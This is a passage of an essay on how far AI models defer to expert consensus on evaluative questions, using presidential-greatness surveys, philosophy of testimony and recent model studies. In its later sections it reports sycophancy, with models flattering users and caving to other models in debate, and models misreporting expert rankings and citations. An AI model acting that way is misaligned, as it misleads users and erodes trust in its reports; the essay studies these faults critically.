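Goldman accepts that the number of experts who agree can matter. If a scientist examines a colleague's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees, her agreement is additional evidence because she might have caught a mistake. But Goldman argues that a novice can't assume this has happened. He also worries about biases shared across a whole field, since a novice who consults more of its members will get the same bias again.

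Coady (2006) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey has raised a related objection. Barnett discusses it in *Belief Dependence* using the case of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first checked whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is, so opinions can depend on each other and still count separately.

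Barnett accepts the observation but defends the principle. In his main example, one person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When the one person calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions didn't copy anyone, and many may have discovered the method for themselves. But anyone who knew they shared a method could have predicted that they would all agree, so on Barnett's account their opinions together count as only one opinion.

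Scholars who share their training don't apply one infallible procedure, so they are less dependent than the chicken experts. But Barnett's idea still suggests giving more weight to agreement in a ranking that would have been hard to predict. The few Republicans on the 2024 panel admired Franklin Roosevelt, which is more surprising than Democratic scholars admiring him and so is better evidence. The Republicans' low scores for Trump deserve more weight for the same reason. Republican and Democratic scholars may still share errors that come from their profession, and adding more scholars of either party won't remove those.

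### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with the reasons they already have once a panel has earned some of their trust. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an expert's belief should *pre-empt*, or replace, those reasons. The person still remembers them but stops weighing them, just as a driver stops at a red light without considering how late she is.

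Raz's main argument is about accuracy. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the expert will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If the layperson always follows the expert, she will be right 80% of the time. If she keeps her own opinion in a random quarter of the disagreements, she will be right 75% of the time.

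Zagzebski supports the point with experiments in which subjects predict whether a green or a red light will flash. If the light is green 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right on 75% of trials. People tend to choose green on 75% of trials, so they would be right only 62.5% of the time if they spread those choices at random.

Lackey replies that a layperson can get the benefit by treating the expert's opinion as strong enough to outweigh her own reasons, without excluding them. Lackey adds that the layperson can do better than the rats by following the expert except when she knows that the expert is wrong. In the example above, if she can recognize a quarter of the expert's mistakes for certain, her accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But to recognize them she needs background knowledge that, under pre-emption, she would have to set aside.

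Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous claim can show that someone isn't an authority after all. Her example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey objects that the prescription could only seem outrageous to a patient because of what the patient already knows about pills, so the patient must still be weighing it against other evidence.

Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh that testimony with the rest of the evidence. Philosophers call this the *total-evidence* view. On this view, experts should be able to explain their opinions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's word. She may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer any questions about it. A model that asserts "Trump was the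 worst president" based only on the survey is in a similar position. It could easily give reasons if a user asked, but they wouldn't be the panel's reasons, because the scholars submitted scores without explanations.

The total-evidence view fits presidential rankings better. Panels disagree about whether Trump or Buchanan belongs in last place, and pre-emption gives no way to choose between them. Under pre-emption, the imagined chatbot of 1948 would also have given Du Bois no weight. A panel's weight as evidence depends partly on how much its members rely on the same sources. Weatherson (2021) likewise argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right way to combine two experts' opinions depends on what one knows about how their evidence is related.

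This also affects the fourth premise, which is plausible for a layperson who has read nothing about Buchanan but less plausible for a language model trained on much of the scholarship. Such a model may be able to spot some of the mistakes in that scholarship, though much of its information comes from the same scholars.

Pre-emption still has some merit when a person's own reasoning is the problem. Sliwa (2012) notes in *In defense of moral testimony* that someone who worries she is biased may only reason her way back to the answer she wanted. A strong partisan might judge her own party's presidents more accurately by accepting the scholars' view without reasoning further.

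### What a consensus could be evidence of

Condorcet's theorem is about the probability of being right, so it applies only to questions that have a right answer. Philosophical work on disagreement usually makes the same assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject sets aside matters of taste and concentrates on disagreements where there is a fact of the matter, or where the participants can reasonably believe there is one. Whether disagreements about presidential greatness belong in that group is disputed.

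*Realists* about value think that some presidents were better than others regardless of what anyone believes. For a realist, agreement among scholars could be evidence of merit, just as agreement among thermometers is evidence of temperature. But realism implies only that there is merit to judge, so a realist could consistently think that scholars judge it badly.

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) takes the middle position that beauty depends on human feelings but some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both praise it, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

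Hume's "true judges" have good sense and delicate perception, are practiced, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. For Hume, their joint verdict is the standard of taste, so their agreement would make a judgment of taste correct, not just be evidence that it is.

Presidential scholars meet some of these conditions well. The surveys ask them to compare presidents, and many have practiced doing so throughout their careers. They are less free from prejudice, since they rate recent presidents of their own party more favorably. They also have nothing like the key to confirm their verdicts. No document could show that a decision made Eisenhower a great president, although archives can show that a historian with a delicate eye for evidence was right to infer that he was behind it.

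Hume also allows for differences that nobody can settle and nobody should be blamed for. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it would be pointless to argue that one of these preferences is the correct one. He says something similar about differences between countries and periods. If the weight someone gives to liberty or to order is partly a matter of temperament, even a panel of perfect judges could disagree about Jackson permanently.

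On a third group of views, there is no shared fact to track. A verdict such as "Jackson was great" may express the speaker's attitudes, or be true only relative to the speaker's standards. A consensus is then evidence of what scholars value, combined with what they know about the record. It can still help a user, as a friend's film recommendation helps someone with similar taste. After studying the record, a user can expect to reach roughly the same verdict as the panel if they care about roughly the same things, but not if they care about very different ones.

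A model doesn't have to choose between these theories before using a survey. Under all of them, agreement is a better reason to defer when the scholars have very different values. A realist would say that such scholars are less likely to share an error. Hume would expect their prejudices to differ. If verdicts depend on each person's standards, a verdict supported by several sets of standards is more likely to fit the user's too.

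### Taking someone's word on values

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with adopting evaluative beliefs on another person's word, even when that person is reliable. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. It would be normal for them to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to ask the friend whether eating animals is wrong and believe the answer without considering the question further.

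McGrath thinks that any theory of morality has to explain this oddness, and that it creates a difficulty for realists. If there are deep moral facts that some people know better than others, deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Robert Hopkins suggests that a person needs a right to a moral belief, which requires some awareness of the reasons for it. On his view, it could be wrong to accept a moral belief on a trustworthy friend's word alone, even if her word offers knowledge.

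Hills's own explanation is that people should aim for *moral understanding* as well as true belief. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and work out what to say about a similar but different case. Testimony easily passes on conclusions but rarely these abilities, which take practice. A user who believes Buchanan was a failed president because she read it in a model's answer has learned one verdict, but if she understands that he did little to stop states from seceding even though he considered secession illegal, she can begin to judge how another president handled a crisis.

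Aesthetic judgments provoke the same suspicion, perhaps more strongly. Someone who has never seen *Jeanne Dielman* can report that critics voted it the greatest film ever made. But if she calls it a masterpiece in her own voice, her friends will assume she has watched it, and may feel misled when they find out she hasn't. Judging a dead president doesn't require this kind of first-hand experience, since historians judge Jackson without having met him. Still, a listener will probably assume that someone who says "Jackson was a terrible president" has her own reasons for thinking so.

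Sliwa thinks that the pessimists have drawn the wrong lesson from strange examples. People take moral advice all the time, and usually nobody objects. In one of her examples, a couple can't tell whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Where relying on testimony does seem wrong, she thinks the problem is something else. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he had to ask, but believing the answer is the best thing he could do.

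Sliwa thinks the trouble in the meat case is controversy. Reasonable and well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so the answer depends on which friend one happens to ask. The same problem arises for questions that aren't moral. If some experts attribute a painting to Monet and others call it a fake, the owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. So even this defense of moral testimony doesn't support adopting one scholar's view of Jackson. It gives more support to accepting that Buchanan was a failure, because hardly any scholars disagree.

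David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, so if an expert is less likely to be mistaken about what to do, it can be admirable to defer to her and sometimes wrong not to. This argument is persuasive when a doctor has to decide tonight whether to withdraw treatment. It is much less persuasive when someone wants to know who the worst president was, because that person usually doesn't have to act on the answer and can remain undecided.

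*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation for the suspicion of moral deference. Deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself is odd on any subject, and the paper argues that moral deference usually looks like a case of this. That would explain why it seems fine to defer to a historian about what Jackson did but not about how much it should count against him, since many users will see the historian as an equal on the second question.

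The pessimists and their critics disagree less than they first appear to. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow advice. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell allows that deferring could almost always be the right choice, even if it would have been better to reach the same belief without deferring. When a user asks a low-stakes question about history and has time to hear the reasons, deferring brings little benefit to offset this drawback.

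### Deferring on the record but not on the weights

If scholars are more expert on the facts than on the weights, a model can practice *split deference*, deferring to them on the facts but not on the weights. In the weighted sum used earlier to represent a verdict, the model would take the scores s from historians and leave the weights w open.

This sometimes settles a ranking anyway. The difference between two presidents' totals is

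V_A − V_B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

where the a's and b's are their scores on each of k standards. If A scores higher than B on every standard, each bracket is positive, so A comes out ahead whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. Lincoln outscored Buchanan on all ten of C-SPAN's qualities. A model that defers to historians on those scores can therefore say that Lincoln was the better president without deferring to anyone about how much moral authority matters compared with economic management. It would be wrong only if the scores were badly off or the list had left out something important.

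Comparing Trump with Buchanan doesn't work this way, because each did worse than the other on some of the ten criteria. Under split deference, a model would then rely on scholars for what each president did and how well he did it, but not for the overall ranking.

The split is less clean in practice than in the formula. Scoring moral authority involves a good deal of evaluation, and scholars' politics may affect that score almost as much as they affect an overall rating. Deference is safest on particular claims, such as what Buchanan told Congress about secession, and becomes riskier as the scores get broader.

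A more serious objection is that knowing the record also trains a person's judgment about what matters. Sliwa compares learning to apply a moral concept with learning to read X-rays. A beginner sees white blotches and can tell the harmless ones from signs of disease only after looking at many images. Similarly, a historian who has studied dozens of administrations may have learned to see which failures did lasting damage and which only looked bad at the time. If so, a model that accepts her facts but ignores how much importance she gives each one discards part of what she knows.

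The objection is right about some weights. C-SPAN counts relations with Congress as a tenth of a president's score, but few people value those relations for their own sake. They matter because they help a president pass laws, avoid shutdowns or win support for a war, and historians know how much difference they made. A model has good reason to defer on a weight like that. That reason doesn't apply to how much equal justice should count against national unity, because two people could agree about every consequence of a compromise over slavery and still disagree about whether it was worth making.

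The surveys offer some evidence on how far training shapes judgment. Republican political scientists sided more with their Democratic colleagues than with PragerU's panel. This could be because studying the presidency teaches people what matters or because the profession passes on its own assumptions, and no survey of scholars alone can show which. Either way, training has not closed the gap between Republican and Democratic scholars on Reagan, and a model has no consensus to defer to on the weights behind that gap.

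## Reporting what experts say without endorsing it

Even where a model has no consensus to defer to, it can still tell the user what the scholars said. A careless report of the 2024 survey might read:

> Historians rank Donald Trump as the worst president in American history.

Most of the panelists were political scientists, but WHYY's copy of an NPR story, *In historians’ Presidents Day survey, Biden vs. Trump*, also calls them historians. The present tense suggests a standing opinion, but the scholars gave their scores in late 2023, before Trump's second term. A reader also can't tell how many people answered or by how much Trump came last.

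### What an accurate report contains

To judge what a survey result is worth, a user needs to know:

- who the organizers asked
- how many people answered
- when they answered
- what they had to score, and on what scale
- how far the main groups on the panel differed
- how large the gaps are between neighboring ranks

Even the number of respondents can be hard to state. The counts for the 2024 survey conflict, for example. In Rottinghaus and Vaughn's table of missing answers, the scores and blanks for each president add up to 247, which is probably the number of forms people opened, including some they abandoned. For a claim about Trump, the most relevant figure is the 181 people who scored him, about a third of the 525 invited.

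A report that meets the standard could read:

In late 2023, before Trump's second term, two political scientists asked 525 scholars of the presidency, mostly fellow political scientists, to score every president from 0 (failure) to 100 (great). The 181 who scored Trump gave him an average of 10.9, the lowest of 45 presidents. James Buchanan was second-lowest, almost six points higher. Democrats gave Trump about 7, while the panel's few Republicans gave him about 31 and put Buchanan last.

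That is a lot to read for someone who only wants to settle a bet. A shorter version can leave the scale and the counts for a follow-up question:

> In a late-2023 survey of presidency scholars, Trump had the lowest average score, though the few Republicans on the panel scored Buchanan lower.

It keeps the date, the panel and the main disagreement, which are the details most likely to change what a user concludes.

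### The case for reporting

Reporting what experts say, without endorsing it, commits a model to very little. Anyone can check the report against the survey, as PolitiFact did with Biden's claim about what experts said, and a developer can check thousands of such answers the same way before releasing a model.

The model also adds no opinion of its own when it reports what experts say. Two companies whose staff disagreed completely about Trump could have their models give the same report, and a user who admires Trump can accept all of it. This matters more for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a columnist, whose readers know whose opinion they are getting.

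A report of what experts say is often what the user wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot who the worst president was may be writing a quiz, checking a half-remembered headline or looking for a place to start an essay. An answer to "Who do scholars consider the worst?" would serve these purposes well enough. It is hard to know how many users are like this, and some clearly want an argument instead.

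Opper's *Donald Trump is one of the worst presidents in American history* shows that models can report the same expert survey accurately and still reach different verdicts. Six models had to vote yes or no on that statement and split evenly. All three that voted yes relied on expert rankings. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly reported that C-SPAN's historians had placed Trump 41st of 44, and voted yes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly cited the same survey but voted no because it considered the statement a contested value judgment. Both reports can be fact-checked without deciding which vote was right.

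Two of the other models described scholars' views less carefully. GLM 5.1 wrote that expert opinion on Trump "remains deeply divided", although Republican, Democratic and independent scholars had all placed him in their bottom five. Gemini 3.1 Pro based its yes on a "broad, bipartisan consensus of historians", which is more accurate but leaves out how few of the scholars were Republicans. Opper's page labels the result of its own poll "Majority — Yes", although the vote was three to three.

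Opper also held an open debate on the statement among the same six models. After Claude compared Trump with Buchanan and Andrew Johnson, DeepSeek changed its answer and called "one of the worst" an overstatement. It still agreed that historians place Trump near the bottom. Opper ran each poll only once, so the results can't show how often any of this happens.

### Ranks look more exact than they are

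A ranked list gives nearly every president his own place, even if scholars saw no real difference between him and the presidents next to him. In 2024, John Tyler came 37th and Zachary Taylor 38th because their averages differed by 0.02 of a point. A model that reports "Tyler ranked above Taylor" is accurate but gives the user almost no information.

Rottinghaus and Vaughn published no margins of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. If s is the typical spread of individual scores and n is the number of scholars, the standard error of the difference between two presidents' averages is about

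SE = s × √(2/n)

With 180 scholars and a spread of 16 points, taken from the 2018 regression, the standard error of a gap between two averages is 1.7 points. A gap must be about 3.4 points, or two standard errors, before chance is unlikely to explain it. Only six of the 44 gaps between neighbors on the 2024 list are that large, and 19 of the 44 are smaller than one point.

Ronald Reagan's 16th place is a typical case. The six presidents closest to him, from John Adams in 13th to George H. W. Bush in 19th, all scored within 3.4 points of him. Reporting his rank as "somewhere between 13th and 19th" would be more honest than reporting it as "16th".

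Within this panel, Trump's last place is more secure than most of the rankings. He scored 5.8 points below Buchanan, the second-largest gap between neighbors on the list, after the drop of almost 12 points from Washington to Theodore Roosevelt. Chance would not easily produce a gap that size, though a panel with more Republicans could close it.

The objection is a good argument against giving bare ranks, but a model can meet it with a few extra words, by giving scores or by saying that a president is "in the middle of the list".

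### Which survey to report

A model that only reports still has to choose a survey, and the choice can decide the answer. The three best-known series have produced five rankings that include Trump:

| Survey | Presidents ranked | Trump | Buchanan | A. Johnson | Pierce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Greatness Project, 2018 | 44 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 41 |
| Siena, 2018 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 40 |
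| C-SPAN, 2021 | 44 | 41 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| Siena, 2022 | 45 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 41 |
| Presidential Greatness Project, 2024 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 42 |

Each of the last three surveys ranked a different president last. A model could name Buchanan, Johnson or Trump and accurately report a real survey each time. But if it chose the survey to match a name it had already picked, it would be presenting its own opinion as the experts'.

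Developers can limit this by fixing a rule before looking at the results. If the rule is to use the latest survey, Trump ranks last. If it is to average the positions in all five, Buchanan ranks last, with Trump and Johnson tied just above him, when position is measured by the share of other presidents who rank lower. Either rule is defensible, so choosing one still takes judgment, but nobody can tailor the choice to one president if it is made in advance. Somebody must also decide which surveys qualify, and PragerU would presumably want its own panel included.

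Reporting what the surveys have in common is safer. All five place Buchanan in the bottom two and Trump in the bottom four. A user who asks for the worst president then gets two names instead of one, but the answer no longer depends on which survey the model found.

### Wikipedia's precedent

Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, writers were to present controversial views "without asserting them" and attribute them to the people who hold them. The rule was partly meant to prevent endless edit wars among contributors from all over the world, who would hold nearly every view on every subject. A chatbot's users are at least as varied as Wikipedia's contributors.

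Under the current rules, an editor may not write that a baseball player is the best, but may write that a named critic considers him the best, or give his batting average. "Many people think" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which people or how many. "Most people think" is acceptable only if at least one published survey supports it.

The rules also forbid the opposite mistake of attributing an uncontested fact to somebody, which makes it look like an opinion. Editors should state such facts plainly. A model that answered "According to election officials, the 2020 election was not stolen" would make this mistake, however carefully it named its source.

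Under *due weight*, an article should cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not their popularity among editors or the general public. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rough test in 2003. An editor should be able to find a majority view in standard reference works, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. Views held by only a tiny minority should generally appear only in articles about those views. This protects against false balance by, for example, keeping the flat-earth view out of an article about the Earth. It would also have let Du Bois into a 1948 article on Reconstruction as a prominent dissenter, though with much less space than the historians who thought Grant a failure.

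If the scholars who rate presidents lean toward one party, an article that represents their views in proportion will lean the same way. Wikipedia allows biased sources and asks editors to balance them with others. A model can do something similar by reporting the party split along with the survey result.

The article on Donald Trump applies these rules in both its introduction and its body. As of 2026, the introduction says that historians and other scholars judged Trump "one of the worst presidents" after his first term. The sentence is in the past tense, covers only the first term and identifies who made the judgment. "One of the worst" also fits all five surveys, whereas "the worst" would fit only two. Much further down, the article gives his rankings in the C-SPAN, Siena and Presidential Greatness Project surveys.

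The article still falls short of the standard above. It doesn't mention how differently Republican and Democratic scholars scored Trump. It also credits the 2018 and 2024 rankings to the American Political Science Association, although two political scientists ran them and the association's presidency section supplied many of the names. A model that learned from the article could easily repeat both faults.

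### When readers hear a verdict anyway

Careful attribution doesn't always stop readers from taking a reported judgment as the writer's own. Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology and politics outlet, accused Wikipedia of labeling Trump "authoritarian". The sentence it objected to states that his actions "have been described as authoritarian and contributing to democratic backsliding". That is worded as a report, but Pirate Wires took it as Wikipedia's verdict.

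Pirate Wires also complained that almost the same sentence appears in several Wikipedia articles, and that this creates an illusion of consensus when a handful of editors and one recurring source are behind it. Whether or not that is true, the wording is weak because "have been described as" doesn't say who did the describing. The article on Trump now attributes the description to researchers, which is better but still vague.

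Users also have reason to take a chatbot's report of a survey as the chatbot's own verdict. If someone asks a friend to name the worst restaurant in town and the friend cites a newspaper's ranking, they will assume the friend trusts the newspaper. Similarly, a model that answers "Who was the worst president?" with a survey implies that the survey is a good guide. It can cancel that implication by adding, for example, "This shows how these scholars judged the presidents, and people who weigh things differently reach other answers." Describing the panel's disagreements also helps, because a report that includes dissent is harder to mistake for the model's own opinion. Some users will still hear an endorsement, but fewer than if the model had written only that historians consider Trump the worst.

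### How accurately models report experts

The case for reporting what experts say depends on models reporting it correctly. None of the recent studies tests models on expert ranking surveys, but several test skills needed to report such surveys.

*Deep research* systems search the web at length and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked whether the links cited by 14 models worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether they supported the claims. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Every provider scored lowest on whether the pages supported the claims, and that score fell as the systems searched more, while the other two stayed about the same. A user who clicks on a citation and finds a page about presidential rankings may therefore trust the claim before checking that the page supports it.

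*DeepTRACE* (2025), from Salesforce's AI research group, found that search engines built on models often gave one-sided, very confident answers to debate questions. Deep research made the answers less overconfident but hardly less one-sided. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The systems tested included GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so current ones may do better.

Models also seem to favor *generics*, which are generalizations with no number attached, such as "historians rank Trump last". A sentence like this hides the fact that the claim comes from a panel. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated generics and other scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5's written answers favored generics for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked them. The study raises the possibility that this explains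 why models' summaries overgeneralize so often.

In Opper's poll on whether Trump was *the* worst president, two models misreported expert rankings. Grok 4.1 Fast, citing C-SPAN and Siena, wrote that scholars consistently rank Warren Harding below Trump. According to Opper, GLM 5 also included Harding. Both models used the claim to support a vote of no. The only presidents ranked below Trump in any of the five surveys are Buchanan, Johnson and Pierce.

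More searching would not necessarily have helped. *Cited but Not Verified* recommends that systems try to understand their sources better before adding more. For the 2024 survey, one twelve-page document contains every item on the list above, so a model needs no other source as long as it reads the tables.

### Questions nobody has surveyed

Experts are surveyed about presidents unusually often. Probably nobody has polled them on most evaluative questions, such as which mayor of a mid-sized city was the worst. A model may then write "experts generally agree" based on only a few texts, or guess what a panel would have said.

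Models are not good at guessing how individual experts would answer, at least in computer security. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave models descriptions of experts and had them fill in security surveys that the real experts had answered. The simulated answers had little in common with the real ones, with zero similarity in most cases. Answers from different models given the same descriptions rarely agreed either. The real experts had not reached a consensus, which would have made any single answer hard to predict. The study recommends such simulations for exploring ideas, not for replacing experts' judgments.

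*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) is more optimistic. The study showed models two government agencies at a time, asked which one people perceive as more liberal, and turned the answers into a scale. This task is easier because many writers have discussed the agencies' reputations, and the model doesn't have to imitate anyone in particular. Asking which of two mayors has the worse reputation among historians might work for the same reasons, if historians have written about both.

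The wording of the question also matters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares a model's own answers to opinion questions with its description of how a group's answers are distributed. The descriptions came closer to real survey results. This favors asking "How would historians divide on this?" over "Answer as a historian", though the study concerned public opinion, not experts. One model's descriptions matched Mongolia's answers better than those of almost any other country, even when it was not told which country to describe, because opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly across the options. A model that always predicts an even split will therefore look well informed about any group that is evenly divided.

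Reading the literature is another substitute for a survey. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used models to trace what physicists have thought about high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. It found no single consensus. Opinion differed between families of materials and shifted as new ones were discovered, and the number of papers behind an idea didn't show how far it had spread. Counting books about a mayor would have similar problems, since people write more about scandals than about competent budgets.

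Older texts may also influence a model's answers more than newer ones. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that models are mostly backward-looking, because their answers reflect the views in their training data. If historians changed their minds about someone last year, most of the text a model was trained on will still give the old opinion.

If nobody has surveyed the experts, a statement like "Historians would probably rank this mayor near the bottom" is a prediction, however good a guess it is, and a model that offers it should label it as one. More often, the model can say that it knows of no survey and cite by name the experts who have written on the question, reporting, for example, that one biographer blames the mayor for the city's bankruptcy and another blames the state. If only one historian has written about her, the model should tell the user.

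## Giving the model's own judgment

If only one historian has written about a mayor, a model could still read the city's budgets and council minutes and decide for itself whether she did a bad job. It could judge a president from the administration's documents in the same way. But models learned most of what they know about presidents from people who had already judged those presidents, so a model's verdict may be only partly its own.

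### What could make a verdict the model's own

If a verdict belonged to someone only when it owed nothing to other people, historians would have no verdicts either. A scholar who calls Buchanan a failure probably first read it in a textbook. The verdict is hers because she can give reasons for it, keeps it when someone merely insists that she is wrong, and would drop it if the reasons turned out to be bad. One can ask the same of a model without deciding whether it has beliefs. Its verdict counts as its own judgment to the extent that it passes three tests:

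- The verdict survives rewording and pressure.
- It rests on stated reasons that a user can check.
- It can depart from the majority view in the model's sources.

A model can resist pressure and still change its answer. If a user produces a letter that puts Buchanan's conduct in a new light, the model should reconsider, but it shouldn't switch to Trump just because the user wrote "Are you sure?"

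A model can give a true reason for a judgment even if that reason had no effect on the judgment. Suppose a model says Buchanan was the worst president because he did so little to stop secession. A user can test this reason by asking the model to imagine that he had acted forcefully in December 1860, and then to judge him again. If the model's opinion of him doesn't improve at all, the reason it gave probably didn't produce its original judgment.

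A model that always agrees with scholars about Lincoln can still pass the test of independence, if it would have disagreed had the record been different. The imagined chatbot of 1948 would have passed only if Du Bois's arguments could have outweighed the far more numerous pages by his opponents in its training data. Disagreeing with one survey isn't enough to pass. Opper's six models all denied that Trump was the worst president, although the most recent ranking put him last, but most of them based their answer on historians' presumed views.

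### Rewording and pressure

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether models favor the same values in short answers and long ones. They gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, the model chose an action. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. The values behind the choices correlated only weakly with those in the first arguments, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved consistency only modestly. The long answers were also less consistent on public issues such as crime and health than on everyday dilemmas, so long answers judging presidents may be inconsistent too.

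These models were far weaker than current ones, and newer models can be steadier, at least about numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking models for a single probability with asking for five weighted estimates. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2% when asked directly, and its five weighted estimates averaged 1.925%. Of the 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect, and only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. In a later experiment, however, asking for weights raised the models' errors by two to four percentage points. None of these results concern values, so they show only that an answer doesn't have to change much with the format of the question.

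*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is a more serious threat to a model's own judgment. A sycophantic model might name Trump as the worse president to a Democrat and Biden to a Republican, and give fluent reasons each time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

Models also give way to other models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts that commenters had disagreed about most. Two models answered separately, then read each other's verdict and explanation and could revise their own, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Claude,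 it changed its first verdict in 3.1% of the dilemmas, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2%. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini, it gave way in 0.6% of the dilemmas, while Gemini gave way in 41.2%.

GPT-4.1 held firm after giving a verdict, but this doesn't show that it alone had a judgment of its own. When the models answered in turn, so that the later ones saw earlier verdicts before giving any, GPT-4.1 conformed much more than Claude did. Its firmness therefore looks more like consistency with its own earlier text than like a settled view. A model that almost never revises may also be ignoring good arguments, and we can't tell from the revision rate alone whether it is doing that or was right the first time.

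### Measuring a political lean

A model could be perfectly consistent and still judge presidents by their party. In Vasilyev's data, the chatbots scored the actions of the two Democratic administrations about four points higher, on average, than those of the two Republican ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. This lean isn't by itself evidence of bias, because the scores may reflect what the administrations did or a defensible standard for judging it. The same is true of the gap between Republican and Democratic scholars over Reagan.

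The chatbots also put Obama, Biden and Trump in the same order as the 2024 panel of scholars. The scores would look the same whether the chatbots weighed the actions for themselves, repeated what scholars think, or picked up a partisan tilt from the rest of their training. An experiment like Javdani and Chang's, which changed the name attached to an economist's statement, would better separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same pardon or executive order twice, change only the president's party, and see whether the score changes.

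Political quizzes are a weaker measure. Nair and Wang cite 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues, which found that models answer political questions differently when they choose from a list than when they write freely. A model may therefore show a political lean on a multiple-choice quiz but not in ordinary conversation, or the reverse.

### When experts are the answer key

One way to test models' judgment is to measure how often they agree with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals, where nobody can look up which idea is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

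To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so about 41% of the time. With so few pairs, chance can move a score by ten points either way, so even Fable 5 only narrowly beat guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

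Some of the failures are plain faults. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved models' stated preferences by as much as 25 percentage points, so even a trivial change in presentation affected their verdicts. Fable 5 scored 60% overall but 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

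Other mismatches may not be mistakes at all. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A flawless judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and the test would mark it wrong on about 12 of the 92 pairs. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% means that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. Errors in the labels therefore explain little of its shortfall, unless the researchers share a blind spot, in which case their agreement overstates how often they are right.

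The calculation also assumes that there is always a better proposal. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of their disagreements. In 17% of cases somebody had misread a proposal, and in 23% the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. Misreading a proposal is a mistake, but a model that gives novelty more weight than the researcher who supplied the label is disagreeing with her, much as an admirer of Jackson disagrees with a critic who knows the same facts.

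### Why a checkable answer makes the difference

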